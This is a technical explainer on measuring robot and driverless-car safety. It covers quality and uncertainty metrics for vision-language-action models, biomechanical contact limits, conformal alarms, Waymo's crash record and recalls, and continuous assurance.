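In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked closely at runs that counted as successes. They tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA, on four simulated tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it in a container and putting it on top of something. Each task had 500 scenes generated by VLATest, so each model made 2,000 attempts.

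Two engineers watched a video of every success and graded it high, medium or low, and a third settled disagreements. For pick-up tasks, a high grade meant the robot went straight to the object and lifted it without hesitating or dropping it. A medium grade allowed one drop, and a low grade meant several drops, repeated failed attempts or a long delay. The first two engineers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85.

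The table gives the number of successes in 500 scenes, with the number of high grades in brackets.

| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 32 (18) | 161 (51) | 191 (132) |
| Move near | 69 (7) | 60 (16) | 104 (55) |
| Put in | 9 (5) | 72 (25) | 42 (24) |
| Put on | 6 (2) | 93 (39) | 69 (30) |
| All four | 116 (32) | 386 (131) | 406 (241) |

Across all four tasks, π0 and SpatialVLA succeeded at almost the same rate (19.3% and 20.3%), but SpatialVLA had nearly twice as many high-grade runs. The engineers gave low grades to 46% of π0's successes and 20% of SpatialVLA's.

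The simulator also wrongly passed 79 runs, for example because the object was already at its destination at the start. For OpenVLA on the "put on" task, there were 13 of these false passes and 6 real successes.

### Measuring uncertainty and smoothness

Grading by hand is slow, so Valle and colleagues tested whether 13 automatic measures could predict the grades. Four of them use the probabilities that a model assigns to its options. OpenVLA, for example, builds each command from tokens, choosing each token from a long list of possible values. With *p* for the probability of each value, the measures are:

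- Token probability: 1 − p_max
- Margin: 1 − (p_max − p_second)
- DeepGini: 1 − Σp²
- Entropy: −Σ p·ln p

If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its uncertainty is 0.30 measured as one minus the highest probability, 0.50 as one minus the gap between the two highest, 0.46 as Gini impurity and 0.80 as entropy in nats. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, these values fall to 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.11.

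Another three uncertainty measures use the commands themselves, on the theory that an uncertain model keeps changing its mind. With *aₜ* for the command at step *t*, they are the average sizes of:

- Change in action: aₜ − aₜ₋₁
- Change in action velocity: aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂
- Change in action acceleration: aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃

The last uncertainty measure, execution variability, runs the model several times on the same input and calculates how much its commands differ.

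Three of the five quality measures apply the same formulas to the actual position of the tool point, a fixed point on the gripper. Root-mean-square jerk is the square root of the average squared jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The fifth measure uses the distance *d* that remains to the goal:

qₜ = ½ · (1 + (dₜ − dₜ₋₁)/d_max)

Suppose the tool point moves through positions 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 centimetres in four steps. It covers 1, 2, 2 and 1 centimetres, so the changes from one step to the next are 1, 0 and −1. The tool-point velocity instability is the average size of these changes, 0.67.

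| Positions (cm) | Changes in velocity | Velocity instability | Root-mean-square jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth: 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Jerky: 0, 3, 2, 5, 6 | −4, 4, −2 | 3.33 | 7.1 |
| Motionless: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The motionless robot gets the best possible score.

The distance measure gives the smooth and jerky paths the same score. Its average over a run depends only on the first distance, the last distance and the number of steps, because the distances in between cancel out. If the goal is at 6 centimetres and d_max is 10, both paths score 0.425.

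### How well do the measures match the grades?

Valle and colleagues compared each measure with the grades using Spearman's rank correlation. In the table, 1 would mean that runs with lower uncertainty or instability always got better grades, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means that those runs tended to get worse grades. The table leaves out OpenVLA's last two tasks, which had only nine and six successes.

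| Task and model | Token probability | Action velocity | Tool-point velocity | Jerk | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, OpenVLA | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pick up, π0 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Pick up, SpatialVLA | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Move near, OpenVLA | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Move near, π0 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
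| Move near, SpatialVLA | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.39 |
| Put in, π0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Put in, SpatialVLA | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Put on, π0 | −0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Put on, SpatialVLA | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.25 |

Every measure works reasonably well for picking up objects. Tool-point velocity instability is the most consistent across the other tasks, and Valle and colleagues recommend it as the quality measure.

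Token probability is riskier to use. π0's more confident runs got better grades when it picked objects up, but worse grades when it put one object on another. In the second task, an alarm that stopped the robot whenever confidence was low would have stopped mostly the better runs. Confidence may have been misleading because a separate part of π0 generates its movements, so the researchers had to take the probabilities from its language model. Entropy kept the expected sign when π0 put one object on another, at 0.37, but was useless for π0 on "put in", at −0.08.

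The "move near" results are weak partly because the engineers gave low grades to runs that left an object in the wrong orientation, which none of the measures tracks. A robot could smoothly tip over an open bottle of water and still score well on them. Removing the wrong-orientation runs raised the correlation for tool-point velocity from 0.38 to 0.48 for π0 and from 0.07 to 0.26 for OpenVLA.

### Telling success from failure

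Valle and colleagues also checked whether the measures separate successful runs from failed ones, which would be useful where no simulator can report the outcome. When π0 picked up objects, its high-grade successes had lower tool-point velocity instability than its failures in about 86% of success-failure pairs. For low-grade successes the figure was 43%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Some failed robots never moved, probably because the model had not found the object, and others got stuck early, so their motion looked smooth on average.

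A minimum-movement check would catch many of these cases. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes counting them separately as low-motion failures.

Distance to goal separated successes from failures best for every model. But this result adds little, because the average distance depends mainly on where the robot ended up, which is close to the definition of success. Measuring the distance also requires the exact position of the goal, and the metric penalises a robot for going around an obstacle.

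Most of the measures can be computed quickly enough to use on a working robot. OpenVLA took 0.36 seconds to compute each command, π0 took 0.49 and SpatialVLA took 0.75. Extracting token probabilities added 0.01, 0.07 and 0.15 seconds, respectively. Execution variability, which requires several runs of the model, added 1.1 to 2.9 seconds. It was also uninformative for OpenVLA, which gave identical commands every time. The published table lists 0.42 seconds for computing π0's jerk, although the text describes the added time as negligible. The entry is probably in milliseconds, because the calculation needs only simple arithmetic.

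### Newer models and real arms

These three models succeeded in at most 38% of scenes on any task, and much better models now exist. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested similar measures on newer models.

Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured successful runs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, before and after changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. On one group of tasks with the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded 69.7% of the time and a model called VLANeXt 68.0%. Their movements changed by very different amounts:

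| Change in successful runs after moving the camera | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Total opening and closing of the gripper | +37.8% | +2.5% |

In one π0.5 run, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still passed. This supports Valle and colleagues' main finding that similar success rates can hide large differences in behaviour. It does not show which differences matter, because nobody graded the runs. Measuring behaviour only in successful runs can also mislead. Higham and colleagues suggest that if a change makes it harder to recover from a bad grasp, the clumsy runs may become failures, and the remaining successes will look more consistent.

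For *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) had fifteen people rate 105 simulated runs by three policies, including π0.5. Among the 81 successes, smoother runs got only slightly better ratings, with a correlation of 0.33. For inserting a peg in a hole, the correlation was −0.55, though this comes from just nine runs. A plausible explanation is that raters preferred runs that lined the peg up precisely, and those were not the smoothest.

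Their own measure, SPECTRA, tracks the objects as well as the robot. It uses 30 scripted demonstrations of a task to identify which spatial relationships hardly vary at each stage, such as the angle between peg and hole. It penalises a run only when those relationships fall outside the demonstrated range. Among successful runs, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings. However, it gives a poor score to a good method that is absent from the demonstrations.

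Genua and colleagues also scored movements of a real robot arm, but a conventional planner or a human operator produced them, not a learned policy. In both their study and that of Valle and colleagues, the evidence linking the measures to human grades therefore comes from simulated runs.

### Smooth movement can still injure someone

All these grades describe how well a robot did its task. The engineers in Valle and colleagues' study marked robots down for hitting objects, but a "move near" run with one collision could still get a medium grade. The grading rules set no limits on force and do not mention people. *Eval-Actions* (2026), in which ten experts graded videos of robots from 1 to 10, likewise presents its criteria as evidence of quality, not as a complete safety certification.

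The smooth path in the earlier example has a velocity instability of 0.67 whether the space at 3 centimetres is empty or contains someone's hand. An emergency stop makes the score worse because it changes the velocity suddenly. A developer who selected robots for smoothness alone could end up with ones that brake too gently.

Engineers measure force and pressure to estimate the danger to a hand. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives limits for both, and ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation formula in an earlier section, uses the same values. The table gives ranges for pressure because the limits vary within a body region.

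| Body region | Force when clamped (N) | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Multiplier for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | None |
| Face | 65 | 110 | None |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |

A contact has to stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit. If a gripper presses a 0.5 cm² edge against the back of a hand with 100 N of force, the force is acceptable but the pressure is 200 N/cm², which is above the lowest limit for that region. Rounding the edge so that it touches 2 cm² reduces the pressure to 50 N/cm². DGUV also tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head.

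### From force to speed

The force limit also restricts how fast an arm may move. In a simple model of an impact, the body acts as a spring of stiffness *k*, and all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it:

½·μ·v² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μ·k)

Here μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part: 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. If a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg, μ is 8 kg. DGUV's measuring method uses a stiffness of 25 N/mm for the chest, and the impact limit is 2 × 140 = 280 N. The highest permitted speed is then 0.63 m/s.

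A smaller contact area lowers the speed limit further. At the breastbone, the impact limit for pressure is 2 × 120 = 240 N/cm². The speed limit is then 0.54 m/s for a contact area of 1 cm² and 0.27 m/s for 0.5 cm². *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these limits, describes the same linear relationship between contact area and permitted speed.

Engineers check the result by driving the robot into a fixed device with a spring and sensors. The device needs to take at least 1,000 readings a second, because the peak can be very short. In their simulated runs, Higham and colleagues recorded movement ten times a second, which is far too slow to capture the peak.

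DGUV also prohibits tests from relying on any force or speed limit that isn't a safety function. If a network normally approaches people at 0.2 m/s but the safety circuit permits 1 m/s, engineers have to test at 1 m/s. This rule is important for learned controllers because the test remains useful even when nobody can predict what the network will do.

### How safe are the limits themselves?

The pressure limits come from an experiment that measured when 100 volunteers began to feel pain. They are set at the third quartile of the volunteers' thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

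A later experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that people began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises. A robot that meets the limits may therefore cause some pain, but a single contact of the kind tested seems unlikely to cause serious injury. The evidence doesn't cover eye injuries, sharp tools or falls caused by a push.

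The limits may also change. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a new international document on biomechanical thresholds, begun in June 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 requires contact force and pressure to be measured.

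### Near misses

Contact is rare in a well-designed workplace, so measures of near misses provide more data. One such measure is time to collision, which is the distance between the robot and a person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person 1.3 metres away who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the time to collision is 0.5 seconds. That leaves little margin for a robot that takes 0.4 seconds to stop.

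Time to collision becomes infinite when the gap isn't closing, so an arm sweeping sideways 5 centimetres from someone's face would look perfectly safe. Distance alone, however, doesn't distinguish an approaching robot from a retreating one.

The margin over the required separation distance combines distance and speed. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1 m/s had to stay at least 1.86 metres from a person. If it were 1.5 metres away at that speed, its margin would be −0.36 metres, even if it touched nobody. The smallest margin in each run is useful to record.

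These measures require trials with people or realistic dummies. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) points out that common test suites such as LIBERO were not designed around human joints or calibrated contact forces.

### Counting violations and their severity

A team can also count how often a robot breaks any stated safety rule. *SafeStage* (2026) defines four rates, with S = 1 if a run succeeds and V = 1 if it violates the rule:

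- Success rate: average of S
- Violation rate: average of V
- Safe success rate: average of S·(1 − V)
- Unsafe success rate: average of S·V

Applied to the 1,600 runs with stationary obstacles in Agarwal's test of a safety filter, they give:

| Rate | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| Violation (a collision) | 83.4% | 25.2% |
| Safe success | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Unsafe success | 44.9% | 8.8% |

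The violation rate alone can mislead, because a robot that never moves has no violations.

None of these rates includes severity. In Agarwal's test, nudging a carton and knocking it off the table both counted as collisions. Dividing the peak force by the limit for the body part that was hit gives a simple scale, on which anything above 1 is a violation. But averages on this scale can be misleading, because forty runs at 10% over the limit have the same total excess as one run at five times the limit, and only the latter is likely to break a bone. It is better to report the number of runs in each severity band, along with the worst run.

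### Turning an uncertainty score into an alarm

Unlike measures of harm, which describe what has already happened, an uncertainty score could warn of trouble in advance, but only if someone decides what score should stop the robot. *ENCP* (2026) notes that, for robots that follow spoken directions, a model's highest probability is not a reliable estimate of how likely its chosen action is to be wrong.

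Calibration means adjusting confidence to match results. If a robot reports 95% confidence in each of 200 runs but succeeds in 150, a calibrated score would have been 75%. *VLAConf* (2026) first scores how closely the model's internal state resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert the score into a probability. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the model's own confidence on the outcomes of its tasks.

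A calibrated confidence score may still be useless. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which runs will fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that calibration also achieves nothing unless another part of the system acts on the score.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without needing calibrated probabilities. To set an alarm that rarely interrupts a good run:

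1. Collect *n* successful runs and record the highest uncertainty score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (n + 1)·(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Stop the robot if its score goes above the threshold.

With 99 runs and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

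The same method can produce a set of possible actions that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose calibration shows that the set must include every action with a probability of 0.2 or more. If the possible actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the set contains two, so the robot asks a person which one to take. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the set contains only one, and the robot proceeds without asking.

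### What breaks the guarantee

A run has many steps, and they are not independent. Even if they were, a 5% error rate per step would give a 92% chance of at least one error in 50 steps. *ENCP* and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore calibrate on whole runs instead of single steps.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. Higham and colleagues found that after the camera moved, a measure of the highest jerk in π0.5's successful runs rose by 49% on one group of tasks. An alarm based on jerk and calibrated before the move would probably have stopped many good runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this problem by training and calibrating failure detectors on deliberately altered scenes.

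Even without any change, the guarantee is only an average. Coverage of 95% could mean 99% in bright light and 59% in dim light, if a tenth of the runs are in dim light. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs, the true coverage of a particular threshold usually lies between 90% and 98%.

For safety, the most important limitation of an alarm calibrated on successful runs is that its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. An alarm that stopped 5% of runs at random would meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would miss 95% of failures. To limit missed failures, the team has to calibrate on failed runs. With 19 recorded failures, it can set the threshold just below their lowest score, and the chance of missing the next failure is then at most 1 in 20. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 recorded failures of the dangerous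 kind. A simulator could supply them, but the guarantee would then apply only to simulated failures.

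## What does evidence from operation add, and does it survive an update?

A machine in daily use meets the real mix of conditions, including some that nobody thought to simulate. Driverless cars have the longest public operating record, most of it from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

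| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the human rate.

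The figures for human drivers come from police crash reports and traffic counts for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely from place to place. After this adjustment, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

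Waymo also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two comparisons don't use this correction.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, and they injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

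### Do outsiders find the same?

Waymo did this analysis itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the list of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, separately studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, the latter close to Waymo's own figure.

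The IIHS researchers first had to clean the crash data. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and until 2025 these included incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

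That judgement is open to dispute, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 203 over the same distance. For Waymo to match that figure, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of its driverless crashes, and they kept every crash in which an airbag deployed.

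The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but a single percentage for how much safer the cars are than human drivers hides a lot of variation.

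Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and many old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on present-day traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Waymo's injury figures could be lower partly because its cars sometimes drive with nobody on board to injure. But airbag deployments show the same reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars probably explain little of it. Remote staff also advise the cars in unusual situations, so the safety record reflects both the cars and their support staff. A company that copied the driving software without the staff could not claim the same record.

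### Is that enough for a claim about deaths?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they almost certainly passed that total in the summer of 2026.

The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died in a crash involving one of the cars. One death raises it to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

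The human fatality rate behind the calculation is also a poor match, because it is a 2013 national average for all roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in a few cities. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Their combined rate is one crash per 200 miles, but each car's own rate is one per 100. Comparing a fleet's own rate with the combined rate would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous, so the 275-million-mile test is too strict in this respect.

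### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's 82% figure doesn't measure how its cars drive on freeways, because the human benchmark leaves freeways out. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and its cars began driving into roadworks the following spring.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding some other hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

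The changes didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

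California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. Five of its 13 operating areas had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo has recalled 4,488 vehicles and still has no final fix. It already has one for a second recall, which covers cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

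None of the 24 closed-lane incidents in the two recalls caused a collision, but this is weak reassurance because the upper confidence bound on the chance of a collision per incident is still 11.7%. That bound also assumes the incidents were independent, which may not hold because seven of them happened on one day.

### How a good average can hide a systematic fault

Both findings about Waymo can be true, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and drives into it half the time, and one in 100 of those entries causes an injury crash. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's current rate of 0.67. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

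The people at risk also change. Passengers and other road users share most of the benefit of fewer crashes, while the danger from this fault falls on road crews, a tiny part of the population. A crew would want to know what fraction of the cars that reach its cones drive through them.

Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistake. If one Waymo misreads a row of cones, every Waymo that follows may misread it too, as the seven entries on 18 May suggest, whereas a human driver following another who misread the cones would probably read them correctly. A fleet can therefore have few incidents for months and then several in one night.

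Such a fault shows up slowly in crash statistics, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything hasn't crashed. To detect it, a company has to record violations as well as crashes, and divide the number of violations by the number of closures its cars encountered instead of by miles driven.

### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

A company can limit the harm from unknown faults by starting with a few cars and adding more as they accumulate miles without failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a formal version of this idea, confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the chance that the next stage will be failure-free. If that limit is high enough, the fleet may grow.

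A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could cause a certain kind of accident. If it does have one, the accident happens at an unknown rate *λ* per mile. After *n* miles without the accident, the chance that the next *m* miles are also free of it is:

(0.9 + 0.1·e^(−λ(n + m))) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−λn))

The assessor doesn't know *λ*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. That answer depends only on how long the next stage is compared with the record so far.

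| Length of the next stage | Chance that it is free of the accident |
|---|---|
| Any length, with no record yet | At least 90% |
| 10 times the record so far | At least 92.7% |
| Equal to the record so far | At least 97.4% |
| A tenth of the record so far | At least 99.6% |

If a fleet of 100 cars has driven for a year without an accident, it could expand to 200 cars for the next six months with at least a 97.4% chance of no accident in that period. Expanding to 1,000 cars for a year would lower that guarantee to 92.7%. The first stage of deployment should be small because its guarantee is the weakest.

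The method assumes that the next stage resembles the previous one. Years of driving on city streets without incident would not justify deploying a large fleet on freeways, because city driving provides no evidence of how the cars handle a freeway closure.

California also issues permits in stages, first for testing with a driver, then for testing without one, and then for deployment. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit for the first stage and six have received one for the second. Three have received a permit to deploy without a driver, but one of them, Cruise, lost it. Companies also need approval to expand their operating domain. In November 2025, the state's motor vehicle department approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas, along with a new vehicle. Waymo then asked a second regulator to approve an updated passenger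 safety plan.

### When the records leave out the kind of failure

Operating records often list failures without describing how the system failed. Salako and Muhammad examine how this affects a reliability claim. Their example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed danger).

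The monitor's failures aren't always obvious. If it allows a movement, analysts can see what happened next, but if it brakes, they have to reconstruct from recorded data whether the car would have crashed. The answer depends on their model of how other drivers would have behaved.

In Salako and Muhammad's scenario, the assessor is 90% confident before operation that the monitor fails in at most about one decision in 10 billion. The missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor doesn't fail. After about 900 billion correct decisions, it fails once. How many more correct decisions does the assessor need to regain 95% confidence?

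| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | About 10 billion |
| The kind of failure, and that neither kind can be rarer than a stated minimum | About 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure, but no minimum for each kind | No number is enough |

The least detailed records lead to the most optimistic assessment of a monitor. A good monitor's failures might all be false alarms. If the assessor can't rule that out, a single recorded missed danger reduces confidence that the monitor is good to zero, because a good monitor would never have missed one. A record that says only "failure" doesn't have this effect, because the failure could have been a false alarm.

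An assessor can avoid the error even if the records don't show what kind each failure was. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The assessor calculates the confidence for each case and uses the lowest.

The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert decisions into crashes per mile. They also leave out near misses and uncertainty about which decisions were wrong. Still, the example is a good reason to record the type of each failure from the first day, since it may be impossible to recover later.

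### Do old miles count for new software?

Waymo updates its software regularly, so its 271.3 million miles come from many versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes for statistical analysis. It evaluates each new release through a separate internal process before putting it on the road.

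That reply is reasonable if the question is what the fleet has done so far, but it doesn't establish that the newest version is as safe as the older ones. A 2025 recall shows how an update can make a car worse.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had long had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the feature had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. After that, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus and made the car drive on.

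The usual safeguard is regression testing, in which engineers run every new version through the same scenarios and look for any that the old version passed and the new one fails. This would have caught the fault if the scenarios had included one where the software might classify the car as blocking a stopped school bus. Engineers can add such a scenario after a real incident, but the tests still cover only situations that someone has thought of or that have already gone wrong.

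Monitoring the fleet caught what testing had missed, but it took time:

- Mid-September 2025: Waymo deploys the release widely.
- 22 September: the first known incident, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring.
- October: engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and identify the cause.
- 30 October: Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule.
- 5 to 17 November: the fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages.

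No collision occurred, but police issued 12 citations. The last was on 14 November, while the fix was still rolling out.

Crash rates would have taken much longer to reveal a problem. If an update doubled Waymo's present rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles to have an 84% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It can drive that far in weeks. Serious crashes are so rare that detecting a doubling would take about 900 million miles, more than three times the total on record.

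Miles driven with the old version can still lend some support to the new version's safety if there is evidence that the new version is no worse. Even a small doubt about that can add millions of failure-free miles to the number needed, as it can when a car moves to a second city. The school-bus release shows why it is risky to assume that the doubt is negligible.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

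If every update required a new approval, companies might delay fixes that would prevent injuries. US law allows medical device makers to agree with the Food and Drug Administration on a plan for future changes when they first seek approval. The plan describes the permitted changes, how the maker will test each one, and how they could affect safety. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

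For the artificial pancreas described earlier, such a plan might allow the maker to retrain the glucose predictor on data from new patients but not to add inputs. It could also set a separate error limit for dangerously low glucose, because errors in that range barely affect the overall average error.

Such a plan works best when the effects of a change are easy to contain. The school-bus fault is a hard case because the company changed one function and the harm appeared in another.

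### Noticing when conditions have changed

Evidence can also expire while the software stays the same, because the world around the machine changes. A monitor for gradual change, or drift, compares recent data with the data from testing. A simple one adds up small differences:

S_next = max(0, S + x − 0.5)

Here *x* might be a warehouse robot's average position error each day, measured in standard deviations above its average during testing. The alarm sounds when S reaches 5. If the error rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 a day and the alarm sounds after about ten days. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about every two and a half years, assuming the errors are normally distributed and independent from day to day. A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

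Sudden departures from the operating domain need a faster check, and the machine also has to respond correctly. In Waymo's recall over flooded roads, for example, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA records that Waymo updated the cars' maps and tightened the weather limits on where they could operate while it worked on a permanent remedy. Narrowing the operating domain takes much less time than retraining a network, and the existing evidence still applies to the conditions that remain.

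A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't report entering one. Waymo's June remedy therefore included better ways to identify planned closures as well as better recognition on the road.

### Safety cases that reopen themselves

All this information is of little use if the safety argument stays as it was on the day of approval. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a design in which operating data can reopen parts of the argument. It adds machine-readable labels to the claims in a GSN diagram:

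1. Before deployment, engineers link each claim to its evidence, to the assumptions behind it and to an estimate of what new evidence would cost.
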